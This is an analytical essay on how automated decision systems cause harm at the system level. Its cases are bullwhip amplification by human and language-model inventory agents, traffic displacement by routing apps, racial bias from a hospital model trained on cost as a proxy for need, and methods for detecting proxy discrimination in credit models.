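Lee and colleagues begin with an ideal chain in which firms have no reason to forecast from past demand, supply is unlimited, placing an order costs nothing extra and prices never change. The cheapest policy is then to restock to a fixed target, so orders vary exactly as much as sales. Dropping these conditions one at a time gives four causes of the bullwhip effect, all of which arise even though the firms act rationally.

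The first cause is forecasting. If high sales this week tend to continue next week, a firm should raise its stock target after a good week, so even the cost-minimising rule amplifies swings in demand. When half of any departure from normal sales carries over to the next week and deliveries take two weeks, orders under this rule have 2.64 times the variance of sales.

The second is rationing. Suppose two shops each need 100 packs, but the manufacturer has only 150 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both shops order 100, each gets 75. If one orders 200 while the other orders 100, the first gets the 100 it needs and the other gets 50. Both therefore inflate their orders, and the manufacturer can no longer tell how many packs customers want. Lee and colleagues recommend allocating scarce goods by past sales instead, as General Motors did with its dealers. That would change the shops'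 incentives without changing their ordering programs.

The third cause is batching, which shows most clearly how little an analyst may learn from one program. Suppose five shops each sell exactly 100 packs every working day and order once a week to save on transport. If all five order on Monday, the supplier receives orders for 2,500 packs that day and none for the rest of the week. If each shop picks a different day, the supplier receives orders for 500 packs a day. An analyst who read one shop's program would find the same weekly order for 500 packs in either case. In practice, orders often bunch together, and Lee and colleagues mention manufacturers that received more than 70% of a month's orders in the last week of the month.

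Finally, firms stock up when a supplier cuts its price, then order little when the price rises again, so their orders follow the supplier's promotions as well as customers' needs.

Smoother orders are not always better for the whole chain. In *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, Fangruo Chen and Rungson Samroengraja studied a factory with limited capacity that supplied several shops, and found that a policy that steadied orders did not necessarily lower total costs. To judge the harm from swings in orders, an analyst needs to know every firm's costs as well as the size of the swings.

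### The Beer Game

Researchers and business schools study the bullwhip effect with the Beer Game, a simulation from around 1960. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the factory decides how many cases of beer to produce, and every other player decides how many to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players cannot talk to each other, and orders and deliveries take time. In one common version, customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This one increase is enough to cause large swings at the factory.

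John Sterman, who analysed the beer game in 1989, blamed the players' reasoning. They tended to forget the beer they had already ordered, and so ordered it again. Lee and colleagues agreed that this happens but pointed out that rational players who knew little about demand would also amplify swings in it. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later ran experiments that removed the usual rational causes, and the amplification persisted, partly because players gave too little weight to beer on its way. The two explanations are compatible but need different remedies, because training players to remember deliveries would not shorten the delays.

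### Language models as inventory managers

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on several inventory tasks, including the Beer Game. In the simplest task, a single agent placed one order for one selling period and balanced the cost of leftovers against the cost of lost sales. People tend to order too close to average demand in this task, and so did most of the models. Only Gemini-2.5-flash-lite avoided the error completely.

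All five models produced a bullwhip effect in the Beer Game, and Gemini's was the worst. Zhao and colleagues divided the standard deviation of one firm's demand by that of the firm below it, and reported two ratios for Gemini, 19.22 and 28.61. These are not directly comparable with the variance ratios above, since a standard deviation ratio of 19.22 is a variance ratio of about 369. Gemini had ordered best when tested alone, so an audit of its single-agent performance would have been misleading about how it would perform in a chain.

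Letting agents see information about their partners usually reduced the amplification. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the two ratios fell from 13.78 to 4.45 and from 23.07 to 10.73. With GPT-4o it almost vanished, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this to agents copying their partners' actions, which makes the stability questionable.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (May 2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues examined how much agents' decisions vary under identical conditions. They put the same model in all four roles and ran a 25-week game 30 times with the same customer demand and instructions. Each case in stock cost 0.50 a week and each case owed to a customer cost 1.00.

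| Model in all four roles | Average total cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The agents' averages are good by human standards. In a 20-week version, student teams averaged 3,207 after the researchers dropped one extreme result, while the best agents averaged 652. (The model behind that figure is Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but Qwen2.5 3B in an appendix table.) The students' results varied widely too, and their best team's result was 696, close to the best agents' average.

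With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders were nearly the same in every run. The wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. These differences grew as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues then held customer demand at four cases every week, and the pattern remained, so the variation must have started with the agents.

### Inconsistent agents and the chain that amplifies them

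Long and colleagues split the variance of an order q into two parts, where D is the path of customer demand over the game:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first part comes from differences in demand, after averaging over the agents' inconsistency. The second part remains when demand is fixed, and would be zero if agents always gave the same answer to the same situation.

To show how the second part grows, they analyse a simplified chain in which each firm sets its stock target from a smoothed forecast plus a random error with variance σ². An error raises one order and lowers the next by the same amount, so the retailer's orders vary by at least 2σ². For the k-th firm up the chain, the variance is at least

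2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)

where Γ is the factor by which each firm amplifies the variance of the orders it receives. Using the 2.87 from the nappy shop's smoothed forecast, the factory's orders would have a variance of at least 71σ², about 36 times the retailer's minimum, even though all four firms are equally inconsistent.

Studying an agent might explain σ². An analyst could give it the same stock, backlog and incoming order many times, measure how much its answers differ, and look inside for the reason. One possible reason is that the agent neglects beer already on order, a mistake that human players make and that Long and colleagues say untrained models tend to make too. That analysis would not explain the factor of 36, which depends on the number of firms, the delays and the other firms' forecasts. In the experiment, the steady retailer and the erratic factory had identical weights.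 The formula is only a guide to that experiment because it allows negative orders and assumes independent errors, and language models need not follow any such ordering rule.

Long and colleagues also tried to make the agents more consistent by sampling 10 or 100 answers for each decision and using the most common one, but the runs still differed widely. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and that random sampling is not the main problem. The test doesn't fully establish this, since their theory implies that even a small remaining inconsistency would grow along the chain.

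The spending limit, which capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, worked better. It halved the relative variation without anyone examining the model, but setting it required knowing roughly how much customers would buy.

Training on simulated games reduced costs the most. Long and colleagues credit system-wide feedback, but in the version they report, each agent's reward depended on its own later costs. The agents shared a single model, which learned from the experience of all four roles. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, orders became slightly steadier, but the whole chain cost more to run than with the untrained model.

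## Route recommendations that shift or worsen congestion

Each car on a road delays the ones behind it. Services such as Google Maps and Waze estimate these delays and direct drivers around them. This helps the driver who takes the advice but adds a car to another road, where it delays other people.

A routing service represents a city as a network of road segments, each with an estimated travel time. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) describes how these services estimate congestion by combining the speeds and locations of the devices they monitor. The service adds up the times along each possible route and picks the route with the smallest total. If traffic builds up during the journey, it may suggest a new route.

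Navigation companies do not publish their exact routing rules. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) assume that each service chooses the best route for each request separately, because no company can make drivers follow a citywide plan or predict whether they would.

### A free road that costs everyone 15 minutes

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city centre every morning. The northern route begins with a narrow road that takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers split evenly between the routes, so everyone's journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

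A short lane joins the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one and takes almost no time to drive. Nobody knows about the lane until a routing service adds it to its map. The first driver to hear of it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. The service then gives everyone the same advice. With all 4,000 cars on them, the narrow roads take 40 minutes each and the journey takes 80. No driver can save time by switching alone, because either old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

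This is *Braess's paradox*, which Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Adding a road can make everyone's journey slower, even though each driver chooses the quickest route. The table shows what happens when only some drivers use the lane, assuming the rest stay evenly split.

| Share of drivers using the lane | Their journey (minutes) | Everyone else's journey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver | 40 | 65 | 65 |
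| 12.5% | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 25% | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 50% | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 75% | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 100% | 80 | – | 80 |

The first driver to switch saves 25 minutes and delays 2,000 others by a hundredth of a minute each, or 20 minutes in total, for a net gain of 5 minutes. Once a quarter of drivers use the lane, the next one to switch saves 20 minutes but delays the others by a total of 25. The service counts only the saving. If the company compared its users with other drivers, it would find its users faster at every level of adoption, even though above 62.5% they would be slower than they were before the service found the lane.

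An analyst who examined the service on a morning when everyone used the lane would find nothing wrong with it. The service would correctly estimate 80 minutes by the lane and 85 by either old route, and it would recommend the lane. It would have given the first driver the same advice, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes and a wide one takes 45. The recommendation rule is therefore the same in every row of the table, but the travel times it receives change. If the analyst also had traffic counts, they could work out how much each extra car slows a narrow road. They would need that figure and the number of drivers following the advice to discover that everyone would arrive 15 minutes sooner without the lane.

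### Quicker journeys past other people's homes

Routing can also harm people who are not travelling. In another invented case, 4,000 drivers use a motorway that takes 10 + T/200 minutes when T drivers use it, so each journey takes 30 minutes. A parallel residential street takes 25 minutes as long as no more than 1,000 cars use it. A routing service moves 1,000 drivers to the street, and both routes now take 25 minutes. Every driver saves five minutes, but 1,000 more cars pass the residents' homes.

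Total travel time has fallen, so a study that measured only travel time would record a success. If the parallel road ran through empty fields, travel times would be the same and hardly anyone would suffer. An analyst could see from the service's rule that it ignores whether a route passes houses, and predict that it would use residential streets whenever they saved time.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* lists French towns, including Tremuson in the west and Lieusaint near Paris, where traffic moved from main roads to smaller ones not built for it, creating new dangers for pedestrians. Many residents blamed routing apps, but a rise in traffic doesn't by itself show that the apps caused it.

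Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, researchers at Berkeley, modelled the effect for Los Angeles in *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (2016). They divided drivers into those with routing apps and those with limited knowledge of low-capacity roads. Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) reproduces part of their results. As the share of drivers with apps rose, the total distance driven fell, but the percentage of drivers spending 10 to 20 minutes on low-capacity roads rose sharply. The shorter distance doesn't show that journeys became quicker.

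### Simulations at different levels of adoption

Alexandre Bayen, one of the Berkeley researchers, also simulated a motorway accident, first with no drivers using apps and then with 20% using them. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* reports that in the second case, cars queuing at the exits worsened congestion on the motorway, and side streets and junctions also filled up. But Bayen said nobody had worked out whether apps made traffic better or worse across a whole region, which he called "an open problem".

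Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics*, simulated about 130,000 vehicles travelling between 2 and 8 pm through part of Fremont, California, where local streets run beside a busy motorway. Some drivers could change route as conditions changed, and the rest followed fixed routes. The researchers raised the share of drivers who could reroute from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points, with three runs at each level. Traffic flowed best when between 30 and 60% of drivers could reroute, and worst at 0, 90 and 100%.

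They also treated congestion as an infection that spreads from road to road, and divided its rate of spread by its rate of recovery. This ratio was lowest when 40% of drivers could reroute. Their fitted rates give a ratio of about 1.34 when 50% could reroute and 1.45 when all could.

As in the lane example, a little rerouting helps but too much makes traffic worse. But the Fremont results cover only one district, and they depend on what drivers without an app know. Bagabaldo and colleagues gave these drivers fixed routes from a calculation, updated every 15 minutes, in which nobody could save time by switching routes. Real drivers without an app probably choose less well, so the simulation may understate how much an app would help them.

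Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes across Florence, Milan and Rome from six routing options offered by four companies, including Google and TomTom, and put them into a traffic simulator. Drivers without the service took the route that seemed fastest based on randomly distorted estimates of each road's travel time. The researchers again varied adoption in steps of 10 percentage points and ran the simulation ten times at each level.

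At full adoption, the number of road segments in use fell by 4 to 14%, depending on the city and service. The effect on carbon dioxide emissions varied much more. In heavy traffic in Milan, universal use of Google Maps or a TomTom option cut emissions by 19 to 22%. In Rome, high adoption of Google Maps raised emissions by 2.2%, and Bing Maps raised them by 9.1%. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the services sent drivers in Rome to major roads that were already crowded, whereas the major roads they recommended in Milan had spare capacity.

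One of TomTom's options weighs fuel consumption against travel time. It did no better at avoiding the problem, and emissions in Rome were lowest when 70% of drivers used it. Its objective includes the fuel that one car burns on a route, but not the extra fuel that other cars burn because that car is in front of them. An engineer reading that objective would see an environmental goal and might expect emissions to be lowest when every driver used the option.

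To isolate the cause, the researchers replaced the cities with a simple grid of identical roads. When all drivers shared one starting point and destination, emissions kept falling as more of them took the fastest route. When the researchers kept the same routing rule but added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first, the reductions levelled off.

In the Los Angeles study, apps moved cars onto small roads, while in the Italian study they moved cars onto major ones, whose share of emissions in Milan rose from 10% to 26%. The models' assumptions about drivers without apps probably explain much of this difference. In the Los Angeles model, these drivers knew little about small roads, so only apps could send them there. The Italian model scattered them at random, so many were already on small roads. Neither result measures where apps put traffic in real cities.

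Another reason for caution about the Italian figures is that the researchers requested routes based on typical traffic, so the services could not react as roads filled up in the simulation. Live services would presumably divert some drivers before a road became so crowded. Cornacchia and colleagues think their results probably understate the real effect because services and drivers keep adapting to each other, but this adaptation could make the effect larger or smaller.

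Other simulations are more favourable to the apps. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, 2021) studied Salt Lake City and, according to Cornacchia and colleagues, found that Google's routing reduced average travel time by 6.5% and emissions by 1.7%. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a model of Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics in which drivers who kept to their usual routes took up to 7% longer, both compared with giving each driver the quickest route and compared with choosing the best set of routes for all drivers. Letting each driver take the quickest route therefore seems to have added little travel time in Rio compared with coordinating everyone's routes.

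AI agents may follow shared information even more uniformly than people do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents repeatedly chose between two roads after receiving the same message. When the researchers replaced an advisory that contained a warning with plain numerical reports, between 96 and 100% of the agents moved at once to the road that had been almost empty. Journeys took 94 to 100 minutes in that round and later settled at about 70. When the researchers replaced the numerical reports with the advisory, every agent avoided the road that the message pointed to, and journeys in later rounds averaged 91 to 96 minutes. The researchers changed the whole message, so they could not attribute the effect to the warning alone.

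### Ten cities on alternate days

Bayen had suggested that apps deliberately spread drivers over different routes, which he thought would require the app companies to work together. Google has since tried a version of this without the other companies. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment that Google Research ran in ten large US cities with outside collaborators, including Bayen. The full study appeared in *Nature Cities* as "Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions".

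In each city, the researchers chose roughly 100 road segments with regular congestion. They changed the Google Maps algorithm so that it favored routes through those segments less than usual. The altered algorithm directed trips away from the segments if an alternative had a similar travel time and similar types of road. For six months, the researchers alternated daily between the altered and ordinary algorithms. The change affected the recommended route for under 2% of the trips they observed.

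The researchers switched whole cities because drivers share the roads. If they had diverted a random half of drivers on the same day, the other half would have enjoyed the emptier road. A comparison of the two groups would have shown the diverted drivers losing time and missed the benefit to everyone else. (Experiments on whole markets face the same difficulty.)

Speeds on the chosen segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5 to 1%. Across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at peak times. A report on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), adds that the alternative routes took about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest ones, and that the chosen segments in Los Angeles had the largest gain of any city, at about 4.6%.

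This is much better evidence about real traffic than the simulations, though it comes from the company that makes the product. Someone who read the altered algorithm could have predicted which trips would move, but not how large the gain would be, because that depended on how close each road was to its capacity.

The experiment compared two versions of Google Maps, so it doesn't answer Bayen's older question of whether cities would have less congestion without routing apps. Speeds and emissions also don't measure what residents experience. Matching the types of road should have kept most motorway traffic off small streets, but Ricardo Olea, a traffic engineer in San Francisco, warned that apps sometimes send drivers through residential areas to save time. According to unwire.hk, California's legislature has passed a bill that would require the state to study how these apps affect local roads.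 The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in September 2026.

Faster roads may also attract more drivers, which would offset some of the gain. Bayen said the team kept its changes small partly for this reason. Switching the algorithm from day to day can't measure that response, because few people will start driving to work after a single day of faster traffic.

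## When the training target is itself a proxy

A model can also harm people without any crowding or competition if its engineers train it on the wrong quantity, as happened with the wholesaler whose records held sales instead of demand. In a widely studied case, US hospitals used a commercial model to choose patients for extra help. The model predicted how much each patient would cost, and the hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of need.

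For *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the model's inputs, scores and training objective, along with patients' medical records. Outside researchers rarely get all of these for a commercial product.

### Equal costs and unequal illness

The extra help was a care-management programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The model used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict total medical costs for the current year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

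The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The researchers measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. They found the same pattern when they compared blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results.

If R is the score, C the patient's actual cost and H the number of chronic conditions, the findings were

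E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

The first line means the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The second line means Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

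Two patients can have the same accurate cost prediction but different levels of illness, because equally ill patients do not all receive the same care. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on one patient and $1,600 on another. An accurate cost prediction of $8,000 then means the first patient has four conditions and the second has five. In the study, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions.

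Obermeyer and colleagues simulated the effect on selection by replacing White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illness recorded after the scores were calculated, so 46.5% measures the size of the gap and is not a prediction of what a retrained model would achieve.

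### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same kinds of input, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black share of patients selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
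| Number of chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected, and the selected patients accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost. Doctors' judgement had raised the Black share much less. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, close to the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

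The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tested a target that combined health and cost, which reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to include such changes in a later version of the product, but they did not report a completed rollout.

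In October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the model as Impact Pro, to show that the model was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, the company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study supports the company's statement about cost, but the regulators were asking about health.

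A later re-analysis got different results depending on whether it measured accuracy by health or by cost. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) found that a different algorithm could reduce the disparity without predicting health less accurately, but could not establish the same for predicting cost.

A federal rule now also prohibits discrimination in the use of "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* that these include tools for deciding who is eligible for certain care. A court later struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, but HHS, the US health department, announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

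### What each inspection would find

The commercial model can be examined in several ways, and only some of them involve the model's internals.

| Inspection | What it would find |
|---|---|
| Ranking the inputs by importance | Past costs strongly affect the score |
| A perfect analysis of the model's circuits | How the model calculates expected cost, and that it does so accurately |
| Comparing scores with later costs, by race | Almost no difference between the groups |
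| Comparing scores with later illness, by race | Black patients are sicker at the same score |
| Comparing costs among equally ill patients | The health system spends less on Black patients |
| Studying patients' access to care | Possible reasons for the lower spending |

The first two inspections cannot find the problem, even in principle, because the model receives only claims, which don't record every illness. Two patients can have identical claims records even though one rarely saw a doctor because she was well and the other because she could not get time off work. The model computes the same activations and the same score for both.

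Knowing how the model uses each input would not fill this gap. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that adding an input can make a model worse at predicting the true outcome when its target is a proxy. An input is better left out if, given the other inputs, it correlates positively with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. Suppose that people who live far from a hospital have lower medical spending but worse health. An analyst could find from the weights that distance lowers the score, but would need health data to learn that distance should raise it. Analysts have other methods of locating an input that stands in for race, but they would also need health data to learn how that input should affect the score.

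Researchers can compare scores with illness without access to the model's internals, but a single average can hide the error. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the commercial score into a forecast of chronic conditions, using synthetic data that the original researchers had released. The forecast averaged 1.35 conditions, close to the true average of 1.36. But it was 0.78 conditions too low for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which made up about a third of the records. That group contained 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients'. Within it, the shortfall was 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients.

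Modenesi and colleagues warn that an audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome. This also applies to the replacement target, the count of chronic conditions. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) points out that many people with diabetes have never been diagnosed, so a model trained on diagnoses underestimates their risk. Counting chronic conditions is probably much better than counting dollars, but a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have too few of either on record.

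### Socio-structural explanations

Andrew Smart and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, both at Google Research, use this case to argue that interpreting a model can require explaining the society around it. The argument in Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, rests on three premises:

1. Whether an explanation is adequate depends on the question somebody is asking.
2. Social structures, such as institutional rules and the distribution of resources, shape a model's data, its target and its use.
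3. For some questions about a model's outputs, these outside influences are an essential part of the answer.

An example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrates the first premise. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. She got it because her exam was the best and because the teacher allowed only one A. The fact that she wrote an original and thoughtful exam does not fully explain her grade, since several students may have done that. Reading her exam more closely would not reveal the teacher's limit on As.

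In the health-care case, Smart and Kasirzadeh ask why the algorithm discriminated against Black patients. They expect a model-centred explanation to highlight cost. They add the socio-structural explanation that Black patients cost less because of exclusion, poor access to care and underinvestment, and that a model built on those costs perpetuates the inequality.

They also write that the algorithm "interprets these lower costs as lower needs", which wrongly attributes the mistake to the algorithm. The model predicted costs, and people chose to treat those predictions as a measure of need. Correcting this wording strengthens their case, because part of the explanation is then a decision made outside the model.

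Smart and Kasirzadeh call model-centred methods valuable, accept that they may suffice for simple tasks such as telling cats from dogs, and say that a full answer in the health-care case must consider both the model and its setting. Socio-structural explanations are hard to produce and do not always help. In their hypothetical hiring example, auditors find that a model deducts points for career breaks, which women take more often to raise children. One proposed remedy is to cap the points for continuous experience, but engineers could not choose a sensible cap without knowing how the model used that input.

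### Whether the documentation was enough

A sceptic could reply that the problem was visible in the model's documentation, since the hospitals wanted to find patients in need and the model's target was total cost, which is obviously different. Smart and Kasirzadeh themselves credit the 2019 study with identifying the cost target as the source of the bias. That study found the disparity by comparing scores with medical records, and reduced it by changing the target, without using a theory of social structure.

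This is a strong reply to any claim that finding or reducing the bias *required* social theory, and later work strengthens it. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) developed a data-based metric that could help engineers choose between targets such as cost and chronic conditions before they deploy a model.

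But the documentation had not been enough in practice. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. The industry knew the target and considered it reasonable, partly because sicker patients do tend to cost more. Nobody could tell from the words "total cost" that the relationship between sickness and cost differs by race, or by how much. Somebody had to suspect a difference and obtain health records to test it. There was reason to suspect one, because researchers had known for at least two decades that spending on Black patients was lower for the same level of need.

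Social explanations also matter for deciding what to do next. Kusner and Loftus argue in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) that several causal explanations can usually fit the same data, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge. In one experiment that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor. This suggests that the relationship between patients and doctors affects who receives care. A new training target could send more Black patients to the programme, but it would not repair that relationship.

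The evidence therefore supports the modest version of Smart and Kasirzadeh's thesis, that explaining some outputs *could* require facts about society. Detecting this harm required health records and data on patients' race. If the manufacturer had kept the target secret, interpretability might have helped by showing that the score estimated spending, though comparing scores with later bills would have suggested the same thing.

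### Delivery times that stop too early

Obermeyer and colleagues expect the same mechanism in other fields. Policing models, for example, predict recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups. Logistics companies also train models on whatever their systems record.

Suppose a parcel company wants to send an extra driver to the district where customers wait longest. It trains a model to predict delivery time, which it measures from dispatch to the driver's final scan. In a district of houses, delivery takes 30 hours on average and every customer gets the parcel at the door. In a district of flats, it takes 26 hours on average, but nobody answers the door for 30% of parcels. The driver scans those in at a collection shop, and customers pick them up 48 hours later on average.

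Customers in the flats therefore wait 26 + 0.3 × 48 = 40.4 hours on average. The model correctly predicts 26 hours, and the company sends the extra driver to the houses. Cost per parcel would be no better a target, because leaving a parcel at the shop saves the driver a second trip and makes the customer travel instead.

These numbers are invented, and the health-care study does not show how large such errors are in parcel delivery, but an analyst would face the same difficulty. If the shop were in the lobby of the flats and customers collected their parcels within an hour, their average wait would be at most 26.3 hours, and the houses would be the right choice. The model's inputs, activations and predictions would not change. To tell the two situations apart, the company would have to ask the shop when customers picked up their parcels.

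## Finding proxy features inside decision models

The hospitals' model did harm because cost was a poor measure of need. A lender can train its model on exactly the outcome it cares about, repayment, and still treat people unfairly if the model uses postcode in place of race. Removing the race column does not prevent this, because other columns contain some of the same information. But the substitution happens inside the model, so an analyst who examines the model has a real chance of finding it.

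### Two tests for proxy use

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define proxy use by two tests. Some part of the model's calculation must be strongly associated with a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and that same part must influence the model's decisions. (A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the definition to private information.)

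Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, half from group A and half from group B. In group A, 400 people live in the north of the city and 100 in the south, and in group B the numbers are reversed. Guessing an applicant's group from their postcode would be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess, so the postcode passes the first test.

For the second test, an analyst replaces each applicant's postcode with that of another applicant chosen at random, changes nothing else and runs the model again. Suppose 120 decisions change, or 12%. About half of the applicants will have drawn a postcode on their own side of the city, so the side they live on must affect the decision for roughly 240 people. They might be applicants with middling incomes, whom the model approves only if they live in the north.

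A part of the model can pass one test and fail the other:

| Part of the model | Guesses the group correctly | Decisions that change when randomised | Proxy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| North or south of the city | 80% | 12% | Yes |
| Preferred bank branch, which has a weight of zero | 80% | 0% | No |
| Suburb or city centre | 50% | 12% | No |

The last row also comes from the postcode. The full postcode reveals an applicant's group, but a model that uses it only to separate suburbs from the centre does not use that information. Analysts therefore have to test both the column and what the model does with it.

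To measure association, Datta and colleagues use

association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where X is the output of the part, Z is the protected attribute and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For the north–south split it is 0.16. The formula counts prediction in both directions because the columns of a large dataset, taken together, nearly always reveal a person's group. A one-way measure would condemn almost every model. Influence is the share of decisions that change in the random swap, here 0.12, and the analyst chooses a threshold for each number.

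Comparing approval rates can miss proxy use altogether. In one of the paper's examples, a bank favours applicants from mostly white postcodes but hides this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline. Offers then have no association with race. Someone who read the bank's rule would find the postcode test inside it. (Records of who accepted a loan would expose the bank too.)

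### Searching a simple model part by part

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so it divides easily into parts. Datta and colleagues' search program uses a dataset to calculate the association and influence of every question and branch, then lists the parts that exceed both thresholds. For each listed part that a person judges unacceptable, a second program tries replacing nearby parts with constants and keeps the replacement that removes the violation with the smallest loss of accuracy.

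One experiment used about 48,000 census records and treated a predicted income above $50,000 as an approved loan. The decision tree was trained without the gender column, but its first split was on relationship status, which included the values "husband" and "wife". The repair program left that split in place and replaced a split on education further down one branch, which made relationship status matter much less to the outcome.

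The search can also find an association that the final decisions obscure. In a dispute that reached the US Supreme Court, the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, declined to promote anyone after an exam because too few minority candidates had qualified. The researchers found that the promotion rule's final output had an association with race of 0.044, while its branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. All three associations are small, and the records covered only 118 firefighters.

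### Proving why one applicant got a loan

Random swaps estimate how often a feature matters across a population, while a logical method can prove which features settled a single decision. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses *abductive explanations*. An abductive explanation is a set of an applicant's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed from it.

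The procedure starts with all of the applicant's features and drops one. A solver searches for any possible applicant who shares the remaining features but would get a different decision. If it finds one, the dropped feature was needed and goes back in; otherwise, the feature stays out. Once every feature has been tried, those that remain are the explanation, although trying them in a different order might produce a different one.

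Their test case is a small neural network trained on a simplified German credit dataset with ten yes-or-no features. It classifies a man called Yahya as a good risk. The explanation for this decision includes his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his wish to buy a car and his being single. Gender is not included, but the researchers had found a rule in the data that no woman was both single and borrowing for a car. The explanation can therefore apply only to men, which they define as proxy discrimination.

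They nevertheless conclude that the decision about Yahya is fair, because women who are *not* single but have the same age, savings and loan length also count as good risks. That conclusion depends on someone deciding that those women are Yahya's equals, which the network cannot establish.

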